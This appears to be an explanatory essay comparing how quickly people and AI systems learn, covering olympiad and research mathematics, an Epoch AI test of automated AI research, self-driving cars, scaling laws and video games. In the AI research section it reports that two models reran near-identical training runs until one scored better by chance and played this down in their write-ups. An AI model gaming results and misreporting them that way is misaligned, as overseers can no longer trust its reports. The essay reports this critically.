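At the end of each stage, Newman listed the mental tools he had used. Comparing those tools with his discoveries separates what he brought to the problem from what he learned during the attempt.

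| What Newman already knew | What he found out by using it |
|---|---|
| Try small cases and look for a pattern | Starting from 1, every second number is a 1 |
| If a proof won't come, look for a counterexample | Starting from 1 2 2, the 2s keep pace with the 1s |
| Assume the statement fails, and look at the first failure | Large numbers appear only a limited number of times |
| A quantity that always falls forces a process to settle | Nothing: he found no such quantity |
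| Finitely many states force a repetition | The gaps between counts decide what comes next, and they stay small |

He already knew everything in the left column but nothing in the right. He solved the problem by fitting together the two entries in the last row. He had known the argument for decades, but could use it only after finding a description of the sequence that it applied to.

### A store of problem types

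One account attributes nearly all of this skill to what is in the left-hand column. In 2010, the educational psychologist John Sweller and his co-authors Richard Clark and Paul Kirschner argued that skill in mathematics comes from a large store of problem types in long-term memory, together with the moves that suit each type. They doubted that there is a general problem-solving skill to teach. Their main evidence was from chess. A master who glances at a position from a real game can rebuild it almost perfectly, while a weaker player cannot. When the pieces are placed at random, most of the master's advantage disappears. The advantage evidently comes from having learned to recognise a huge number of typical positions, rather than from a better memory for pieces in general.

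Olympiad solvers do recognise types. On his blog, vEnhance, Chen recalls working on a problem from the 2024 shortlist and realising that its key idea was that of a 2011 problem, disguised. In another example, Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad, contestants had to find every pair of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. The trick is to consider *ab* + 1. For suitable *n*, this number divides both expressions, and the rest follows in a few lines. Chen knew of no solution without this idea. He traces it, though it seems to come from nowhere, to a technique from a 2005 olympiad problem, so contestants who had studied that problem had an advantage.

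The research mathematician Roman Sauer describes something similar in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. He says one of his own is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another field.

Having the right trick in memory is not enough, though. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with the radiation problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker had devised decades before. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, and weaker rays would harm neither. The doctors can solve this by aiming many weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

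Only about 10 per cent of students found this solution unaided. Gick and Holyoak had others first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it were mined to explode under a large force, so the general split his army into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time. About 30 per cent of these students then solved the radiation problem without prompting. Once the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the share rose to about 75 per cent. So most of the students could use the analogy, but fewer than half of those thought of it without the hint. In later experiments, students who had compared two such stories were more likely to find the solution without a hint, presumably because comparing them drew attention to the shared idea rather than the details of each story.

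Newman's attempt followed the same course. He already knew the finite-states argument, but he thought of using it only after two false starts, and nobody gave him a hint. Knowing many tricks explains what he could do once he thought of the argument, but not what made him think of it.

### Search in working memory

A second account gives more weight to the search, in which the solver holds several pieces of an unfamiliar problem in mind, recombines them and discards what fails. On this view, the main limit is working memory. Adam Chuderski and Jan Jastrzębski tested this in 2018 by giving 318 adults 40 "insight problems", which people often solve with a sudden aha. For example, the solver might have to correct the false sum IV = III + III by moving one matchstick. (Moving the I to the other side of the V turns 4 into 6.) The adults also did 13 working memory tasks and four reasoning tests.

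Working memory predicted about 52 per cent of the variation in insight scores (a correlation of about 0.72). Insight and reasoning shared about 85 per cent of their variation (a correlation of 0.92), so people ranked almost the same on both sets of tests. The link with working memory was just as strong for problems people solved suddenly as for those they worked out step by step. Chuderski and Jastrzębski concluded that there is little special about insight.

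Newman ran into this limit too. In his problem, each number is both an entry in the sequence and a count of other entries. He writes in Second Thoughts that switching between the two roles gave him a headache, as if his brain had to keep moving each number from one mental slot to another. In a sequence starting 3 3, he also wrote a 2 after the third 4 where the rule gives a 3, a mistake he doesn't mention.

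These results don't refute Sweller. Insight problems are meant to need no special knowledge, so knowing many problem types could hardly have affected the scores. Olympiad problems do need such knowledge, and there the two accounts work together. Newman already knew the phrase "eventually periodic", so he could treat the two lines of algebra that define it as a single item, which left him more working memory for the rest of the problem. His slowness doesn't help us choose between the accounts either, because over forty years he had lost practice and may also have lost some working memory.

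### Is this learning at all?

Newman listed the mathematician among cases of learning from few examples, but nobody gave Newman any examples of a solution to this problem. One objection is that sample efficiency means nothing here, because people often do things that nobody has done before and so have had no samples of them. The reply is that we can still judge efficiency, at least loosely, wherever a task includes some learning, and that the line between learning and other kinds of thinking is blurred.

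By the end, Newman had written out ten sequences. He noticed the alternation in them before he could prove it, and one of them refuted his first guess, so in that sense he learned from ten samples. But he made them from a rule he already had, so they contained no information that wasn't in the problem statement, and he could have made a thousand more the same way. He was short of time and good ideas about where to look, so hours and attempts are better measures of his learning in this case than the number of examples.

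Lee (2024), in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience*, argues that learning was central to finding the trick. Lee, a journalist, divides Newman's work into two levels. He calls applying known strategies, such as trying small examples, "inference", the term for using a neural network, and thought it should be straightforward to train a language model to do it. But there are endless examples to try and endless statements to prove, and Newman used his growing feel for the problem to judge which were worth pursuing. Lee calls this second process "training", the term for building a neural network. He believed that language models of the time could not do it because they could not learn a new concept while in use.

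A stricter test would be whether the gain lasts. Someone who has seen the gaps trick once should be quicker with the next problem of that kind, just as Harlow's monkeys got quicker with each new pair of objects. If so, the person learned something from solving the first problem, even if the solving itself was mostly reasoning.

### From AlphaProof to olympiad gold

AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, prompted Newman's experiment. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Together with a second system for geometry, it solved four of that year's six problems. Some took up to three days, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. Newman understood AlphaProof to combine a language model trained on millions of proofs with a search over possible next steps, and guessed that it might try millions of paths. AlphaProof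 also did something like Lee's second process. During the contest, it generated variations of a problem, proved some of them and trained on the results until it could solve the original.

AlphaProof solved number 6, the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved, but it failed on Newman's problem. One of Newman's readers suggested that number 6 needs a long chain of observations but no new way of seeing the problem, whereas every solution to number 3 that the reader had found used something like the grid. Another possible explanation, the reader said, is that problems about counting and arrangement may be clumsy to write in Lean. According to the blog Lemmata, AlphaProof's solution to the one high-difficulty problem it solved was laborious, but it did find the trick needed for number 2, which was of medium difficulty.

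A year later, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and had one submission per problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this result showed little. On Chen's difficulty ratings, the five solved problems scored between 5 and 25, well below the hardest problem AlphaProof had solved, which scored 40. Most of the five could be solved by carefully following the obvious approach.

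The first problem, about covering a triangle of points with a given number of lines, did require an insight. A person sees that for any triangle above a certain size, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so it is enough to solve the smallest case. Chen explains this step in one sentence. The models also proved it, but apparently they could not picture the smaller triangle, so they worked around the insight with paragraphs of algebra.

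That wasn't possible with the sixth problem, which Chen rated 50. The solver has to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays uncovered. The natural guess is 4,048 tiles, but the right answer is 2,112. No model found the answer, let alone a proof. Epoch AI describes the problem as needing abstraction, creativity and a long chain of steps together.

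Repeated attempts helped a lot at this stage. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four tries at each 2025 problem. For each try, the model generated 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout to pick one, so the best of the four tries drew on 128 solutions. The model still fell short of a medal, fully solving one of the six problems and earning partial credit on two more.

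### The open problems of 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions and are designed to be solvable in a few hours, neither of which is guaranteed for research problems. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions right. In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems.

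Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, considered at that point whether the models might be particularly good at finding counterexamples. They had solved most of their famous problems that way. But Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, points out that "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some threshold is a sum of three primes. Formally, that threshold is a counterexample to the claim that no threshold works. Yet nobody would say that Vinogradov had found a counterexample, because his work went into proving the result for large numbers, not into searching for a threshold. Gowers also reasoned that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a very large number of results.

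Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about one in eleven. The average result took around three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. According to OpenAI, almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

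Some results took much more effort. The October release included a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, do not lie in a whole strip where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. The proof is 199 pages long and did not come from the standard procedure. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, says another prominent result, from September, took 88 hours, and stresses how much human research preceded it. Later in October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI says the proof was formalised in Lean a day after the models found it.

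The Riemann hypothesis itself, which places all the zeros in question on a single line, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in collaboration with Claude, so a specialist took part throughout. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean. No person could hold such a proof in mind, or write it out in a lifetime. Whatever ideas it contains, finding it was very different from Newman's few hours with a yellow pad.

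The autumn's results contradict the theory about counterexamples. Of the 372 October results, 78 (21 per cent) were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at the top 300. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results in that group, compared with about a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

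One of these proofs, about rational solutions of equations, seems to contain a trick. In 1970 mathematicians had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They hoped to extend this result to fractions by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula, but nobody could. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, expects human mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers. Sauer found his own favourite trick in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and he calls those solutions deeply creative. The model used a trick it had read about on both problems, like a participant in Gick and Holyoak's experiment who applies the fortress story without a hint.

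### A human invention that two models could not match

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether a model could invent a method for training language models as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing this method. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

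On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its version slowed training, and accounting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both played this down in their write-ups. The AI company Prime Intellect also tested models as researchers without internet access, and none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

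The contrast between the models' successes in mathematics and their poor results here may partly reflect how they were tested. OpenAI reported the successes from 4,000 problems, whereas Epoch gave one problem to two models. At a success rate of one in eleven, two attempts would both fail about 82 per cent of the time. The October proofs also came from an unreleased model, while Epoch tested older, public ones.

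If the contrast is real, proof checkers can be at most part of the explanation. Lean can reject a wrong proof at once and with certainty, which no training run can do for a bad method. But the gold medal proofs of 2025 were in prose, and 58 per cent of the October results had no complete Lean certificate when OpenAI released them. (Of the 372, it has since withdrawn three and repaired 14.) Epoch's models also had an automatic score to work towards, but it was slow, expensive and noisy, so a useless change could look like progress. A mathematician working in prose gets feedback that is less certain than Lean's but far less noisy than Epoch's score, because each step of an argument either follows or doesn't.

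Training data is another possible explanation. Mathematics has a vast supply of problems with checkable answers, which developers can use to train a model by reinforcement learning. It is much harder to train a model on research projects that take thousands of hours of computing. The models' store of practised problems resembles the store of problem types that Sweller credits to human experts, but it is far larger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared such models to a student who practises for 10,000 hours. This reliance on practice would explain why the skill carried over so poorly to a neighbouring field that also uses a lot of mathematics.

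The kind of idea seems to matter less. Learning from one's own mistakes is hardly a stranger idea than avoiding a definition that everyone had tried to find. The task also stayed hard when Epoch removed the need for an idea. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the original paper, and two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. None of the three matched the original result. By contrast, three-quarters of Gick and Holyoak's students found the answer once they were given a hint about the fortress story. The models fell short even though they had been given the method or had probably seen it, so a good part of what they lacked was skill in carrying out an experiment and reading its results.

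## Learning to drive

People seem furthest ahead of machines in learning to drive. A teenager usually practises for between 20 and 100 hours before driving alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. At an assumed 20 miles an hour, that is nearly 14 million hours. Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with the company's software driving and a person supervising.

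These totals don't measure how much practice a machine needs. Waymo drove most of its driverless miles carrying passengers, after it had judged the system good enough, so they partly reflect use rather than learning. But they also leave out the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo trained its system. The teenager's hours are easier to count, but the count stops at the licence, when new drivers still have much to learn.

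### What a new driver can do

Beginners learn to handle the car faster than they learn the rest of driving. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, cite a finding that beginners can steer, brake, turn and keep in lane reasonably well after about six hours. The usual recommendation in the United States is 50 hours of supervised practice, while Queensland requires 100 and Victoria 120. No body of evidence supports any of these three figures.

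The amount of practice learners get varies a lot. Researchers recorded the driving of 82 teenagers in Virginia, which requires 45 hours of practice. The half who practised less averaged 17 hours and the other half averaged 52.7, according to the National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025). Nearly nine in ten practice trips were on familiar roads.

Learners rarely crash while a parent sits beside them, choosing easy conditions and stepping in when necessary. Their risk rises when they start driving alone. The National Institutes of Health's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* reports that teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in the three months after licensing as in their last three months on a learner's permit. The National Academies' *Preventing Teen Motor Crashes*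 (2007) reports that new drivers have 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles in their first 250 miles after licensing and 2.0 in the next 250.

According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, new drivers improve fastest in their first 1,000 miles and six months of driving alone, then more slowly over the following years. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, those in their early twenties had 572, and those in their thirties had 328. Youth explains some of this difference, but people who learn later in life also crash more in their first years of driving.

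Learning to drive as safely as an ordinary adult probably takes a person hundreds or thousands of hours, since someone who drives for an hour a day has about 1,800 hours of experience after five years. The commonly quoted few dozen hours is the time it takes to get a licence.

### A stricter standard for machines

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where they operate, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo calculated these rates itself from crash reports that federal rules require, and adjusted the human rates to match the areas where its cars drive most.

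This comparison is with human drivers in general. In *Teenagers*, a page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Rebecca Weast puts the crash rate of American teenagers at over four times that of drivers aged 20 and older. Four times Waymo's human benchmark would be about 15 injury crashes per million miles, more than 20 times Waymo's own rate. This estimate is rough, but we clearly license teenagers at a level of safety that would put a taxi company out of business.

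Serious crashes are so rare that reaching the higher standard by experience alone takes a huge amount of driving. At a rate of 0.21 per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 400 years. People must therefore learn to avoid these crashes from near misses and warnings rather than from the crashes themselves. They also already know that being hit by a heavy object can injure them.

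A machine without that knowledge has to train on many more dangerous situations, few of which occur on ordinary roads. Waymo (2026) describes one way to supply them, a simulator that can generate a tornado or an elephant on the road. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive three-dimensional scenes. Some of the machine's enormous total is therefore needed to achieve a level of safety that no teenager matches.

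In other respects, the teenager has to handle a wider range of conditions. Waymo's figures come from five metropolitan areas, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, whereas a new licence usually lets the teenager drive on mountain passes, on farm tracks and in cities they have never visited.

### Machines that start with experience

An early model from Wayve, a British company, learned from under 40 hours of driving around Cambridge, about as much as a teenager gets, and could soon drive around the block, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. So a machine can also learn to drive in a few dozen hours if the target is low enough.

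Wayve later trained a much more general model and took it from Britain to the United States, where traffic keeps to the right. It did poorly at first, but EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that it improved fivefold after 100 hours of American driving data. After 500 hours, it was approaching its performance in Britain, according to Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*.

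British tourists make the same switch when they leave an airport car park, though they presumably drive less well than usual that day. The tourist and the machine can both already drive, so this comparison is fairer than one between a teenager and an untrained network. The machine still needs far more practice than the person.

The model needed less extra training for each new place once it had trained on driving from more places. In Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), a single model drove in 90 cities on three continents with no retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from 14 per cent of them. By 2026 the number of cities had passed 500, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company. As with Harlow's monkeys, long and varied experience had made the next case easier. But a human supervised the driving on the 90-city tour, so it shows that the model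 copes with unfamiliar roads under supervision, not that it can drive on them safely alone.

Waymo's system now starts with knowledge from outside driving too. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a component for understanding complicated scenes, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on its own driving data. To learn how much driving data this saves, we would need to compare the system with the same one trained without Gemini.

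| Learner | Target | Driving experience |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Handle the car | About 6 hours |
| Person | Get a licence | Roughly 20 to 100 hours |
| Person | Get through the fastest improvement | A further 1,000 miles alone |
| Wayve, early system | Drive around the block | Under 40 hours |
| Wayve, general model | Switch from British to American roads | 500 extra hours |
| Wayve, broader model | Cope with a new city, supervised | In some cities, none |

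### Sixteen years before the first lesson

Before their first driving lesson, teenagers can already judge how fast things are moving, and they know that a child may run after a ball. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a teenager's nearly two decades of life before driving lessons are the pretraining, and that the 30 or so hours of lessons are only the fine-tuning. If so, it is misleading to compare a teenager with a network trained from scratch.

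Patel anticipates this objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the teenager's practice at about 20 hours and says that even adding 16 years of physical experience leaves the total three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years at 15 waking hours a day is about 88,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles would take about 3,800 times as long. Waymo's driverless miles would take only about 155 times as long, so his estimate works for Waymo only if we count simulated driving too. The estimate also assumes that the companies needed all the driving they did.

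Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied beneath the essay. He agreed that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's training data is unfair. In the fairer comparison he proposed, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then get 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

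The essay's author doubted that it would be so much easier, partly because the model might not fit in a car's computer. The author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero, a game-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That model would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years of driving is about 17,500 hours, which is a fifth of a teenager's waking life but almost 600 times as long as 30 hours of lessons. So even if the guess is right, the machine's strength would be learning to drive quickly from scratch, whereas the teenager's is making good use of experience that had little to do with driving.

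The author also conceded that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, which is much of what Byrnes was claiming. Byrnes's thought experiment has the same form as the teenager's history, and nobody in the discussion could name a machine that passes it.

### Does mental replay count as practice?

If people rehearse their experiences much as EfficientZero plays its simulated games, a learner might practise each lesson many times between sessions, and 30 hours would undercount the learner's practice.

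Byrnes thinks this confuses two questions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trained on 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 games with an outside simulator and could play the rest "in its head", that would help an engineer with little data and a lot of computing power. But anyone trying to understand how AlphaZero learns, or to compare it with a person, would still want to know about the 40 million. Byrnes adds that people mostly don't attend to the world while they replay a memory, so replay takes the place of new data and doesn't add much to the total.

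Another commenter suggested that human replay might be mostly unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real time. Byrnes found this implausible but didn't explain why. Without such a speed-up, replay can't contribute much, because a teenager would need 11 hours a day for nine months to go over 30 hours of lessons a hundred times. Byrnes is right that a comparison of learning methods has to include replay, and it should count both Waymo's simulated miles and anything the teenager rehearses. Leaving replay out makes sense only if real driving is the scarce resource we care about.

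### Counting words and images

Patel bases his broader argument on word counts. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and his "close to a million fold" would require 200 trillion. The largest figure for an open model in the LessWrong essay is 40 trillion, which is 200,000 times the human figure.

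People also see, hear and touch things, and Patel thinks this sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The essay instead starts from measurements showing that the eye sends roughly 10 million bits a second to the brain. By age 12, that adds up to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text at 4 bits each. Converted to tokens, the essay's figure is at least several hundred times Patel's. He was presumably thinking of the compressed form in which a model would receive a scene, while the essay counts everything that leaves the eye, including a lot of repetition.

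By the essay's count, a child receives more data than a language model. Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind miss nearly all of that data, yet are about as intelligent as everyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes also points out that if we count what people see, we should count the images and video in a model's training.

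This answer works well for language and reasoning but poorly for driving. Byrnes himself makes an exception for situations where the missing sense is directly relevant, and driving is an obvious one. A teenager's years of watching things move may matter little for algebra, but they could explain much of why the teenager learns to drive so quickly.

### What evolution could have passed on

Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that a trained model wouldn't fit in the human genome, which is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes.

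His figure is generous. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can hold 2 bits per letter, or 0.75 gigabytes in total. The biggest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights, which take up about 760 gigabytes at two bytes each, a thousand times as much. People therefore don't inherit anything like a finished set of weights.

But the genome's limited storage doesn't limit how much experience it can save a learner. For example, many image-recognition networks use the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. A programmer can specify that in a line or two, and the network then doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Evolution could have supplied many short rules of this kind, along with drives such as curiosity that direct a child towards useful experience. Patel similarly thinks that evolution probably found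 good settings and goals for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

Inheritance could therefore explain human sample efficiency, though through short rules rather than stored knowledge. These rules could be general, like curiosity, or specific to seeing, moving or language, so it remains unclear whether fast learning draws on one skill or several.

### Why a new skill still costs so much

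Patel's second reply to the argument from evolution is that even after pretraining, models need far more training than people do to learn a new skill. If the trillions of tokens in pretraining merely bring a model to the level of a newborn, or even an educated adult, it should then learn its next skill with little further training. But AI developers pay large numbers of experts to produce examples for each new task, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice.

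This is his best argument, because it compares two learners who both have a head start. Wayve's 500 hours on American roads are a similar case. But the argument applies mainly to learning that changes a model's weights. The LessWrong essay notes that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once.

Developers have also had little reason to economise on training, because they can spread its cost over billions of uses. The amount of training they use is therefore an upper limit on what a model needs. We don't know how much less they could use if examples were scarce.

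### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and leading models at about 5 trillion weights. If we treat a synapse as a weight, a bigger model might close the gap. Patel says it can't, and we can derive his reason from a standard formula for a language model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

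loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second term is the error added by having too few weights, and the third is the error added by too little data. Researchers estimate the constants from many training runs.

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. With a fixed budget, a developer who adds 1 per cent more weights has to give up about 1 per cent of the data. This lowers the weights penalty by α per cent and raises the data penalty by β per cent. At the best split, the two changes cancel out, so:

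α × (weights penalty) = β × (data penalty)

The weights penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and their sum is (1 + β/α) times the data penalty. With unlimited weights, the weights penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old level. Since the data penalty is *B*/*D*^β, the data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). In the 2022 Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. That gives 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If both constants were 0.35, the factor would be about 7.

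The result depends on starting from the best split. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than that split calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The last row of this table shows the effect.

| Starting model | Weights afterwards | Reduction in data for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 20 times as many | 4.5 times |
| Best split | 100 times as many | 6 times |
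| Best split | Unlimited | 8.5 times |
| A tenth of the weights, ten times the data | Unlimited | About 200 times |

The last row may apply to cars. The essay estimates that Tesla's onboard computer, with 16 gigabytes of memory, has room for at most 32 billion compact weights, less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. If driving follows a similar formula, a small onboard model needs a huge amount of data to make up for its size. That would explain part of the fleets' need for so many miles, even if people and machines learn in the same way. But the formula's constants come from text, and those for driving could be quite different.

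The gap for language is a factor of 50,000 or more, so even a factor of 200 would leave a factor of at least 250. But the formula also assumes that equal loss means equal ability. The essay notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022, so people evidently reach their abilities without a low loss. The formula also describes only one way of training, in which the model mostly sees each token once, so it doesn't show what a better method would achieve. Patel himself concludes that people are on a different curve altogether.

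Some researchers have been looking for such methods by spending more computing power on less data. The essay describes several results:

- Going through the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much text.
- Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, then added them to the training data. This gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text.
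- A group led by a different Lee from the journalist (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns, each produced by a hidden rule. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.
- Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside its own simulation, which it had built from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It beat earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

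The gains on text are real but small compared with the gap. Dreamer 4's gain is much larger, but it comes from one game whose rules never change, and Waymo and Tesla already train inside learned simulations of the road. According to the essay, methods like these will probably close most of the remaining gap, though they will need more computing. Byrnes expects that closing it will require a different kind of algorithm. The experiments so far are consistent with both views.

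### Where the teenager's speed comes from

Learning to drive is weaker evidence for a single fast-learning skill than it seems. People learn to handle a car in hours, but they build on years of seeing and moving. They take much longer to learn to recognise hazards, and have many crashes while they learn. Neither kind of learning looks much like working out a grid puzzle from two examples.

We still need to explain how people turn so much loosely related experience into a new skill with so little practice. This could be one general ability. Newman did something comparable when he adapted an old argument about finite states to a sequence he had never seen. But he drew on mathematical experience, and someone might be good at reusing that kind of knowledge and slow to reuse what they know about moving objects. We would have to test the same people on both to find out whether the ability is general.

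Machines can clearly have one of these two skills without the other. Waymo was carrying passengers without a human driver when language models still failed most grid puzzles, and the models that now solve those puzzles did not learn to drive as a result. The two skills have since become more closely linked, because Google's Gemini models do well on the puzzles and one of them helped to train part of Waymo's driving system. But Waymo still had to fine-tune that part on its own driving data, so the puzzle-solver and the driving system share general knowledge, while driving itself required separate training.

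## Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

A teenager starts learning to drive after about sixteen years of seeing and moving, and no experiment can remove those years to measure how much they helped. Video games allow something close to that experiment, because a researcher can redraw a game until most of what the player knows about the world no longer applies. Games also differ from grid puzzles because the player gets no solved examples and has to gather evidence by trying things.

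### When a game stops making sense

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids hazards, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then altered it in several ways, mostly by changing the graphics while keeping the layout and rules the same.

| Change to the game | What the player could no longer rely on |
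|---|---|
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | Recognising a key, a ladder or a fire |
| Misleading pictures | Avoiding things that look dangerous |
| Patterns all over the empty background | Telling objects from background |
| Disguised ladders and platforms | Seeing where it is possible to stand or climb |
| A different look for each copy of the same thing | Expecting similar-looking things to behave alike |
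| The whole scene turned on its side | Knowing which way things fall |

People finished the original game in about two minutes. Changing only the pictures roughly doubled their time, and when the researchers changed the game so that most of the players' prior knowledge no longer helped, they needed over 20 minutes. A reinforcement learning program took about as long with the new pictures as with the old ones, because it started with no knowledge of objects such as ladders.

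The most general knowledge helped players the most. They coped fairly well without knowing what a fire looks like, but did much worse when they couldn't pick out the objects on the screen or when things of the same kind no longer looked alike.

So prior knowledge made these players about ten times faster. Its full effect was probably larger, because even in the strangest version they knew that a game has a goal and that the arrow keys move something. A better way of learning may explain some of the remaining speed, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

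A program that starts with no knowledge of a game can catch up with people if it gets a couple of hours to practise. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Its median score was 109 per cent of a human tester's after similar practice. DQN, an earlier program, had needed about 500 times as much play to do that well. But two hours is a long time in a simple game. Someone who finishes Dubey's platform game in two minutes could finish it sixty times in that time. EfficientZero also had to learn each Atari game from scratch.

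### A board game chosen for its obscurity

Language models already know a lot before they play a game, but it is unclear whether they learn anything more by playing it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test using Earthborne Rangers, a game in which the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. Epoch AI wanted a game that models would play badly at first, with no obvious barrier to getting better.

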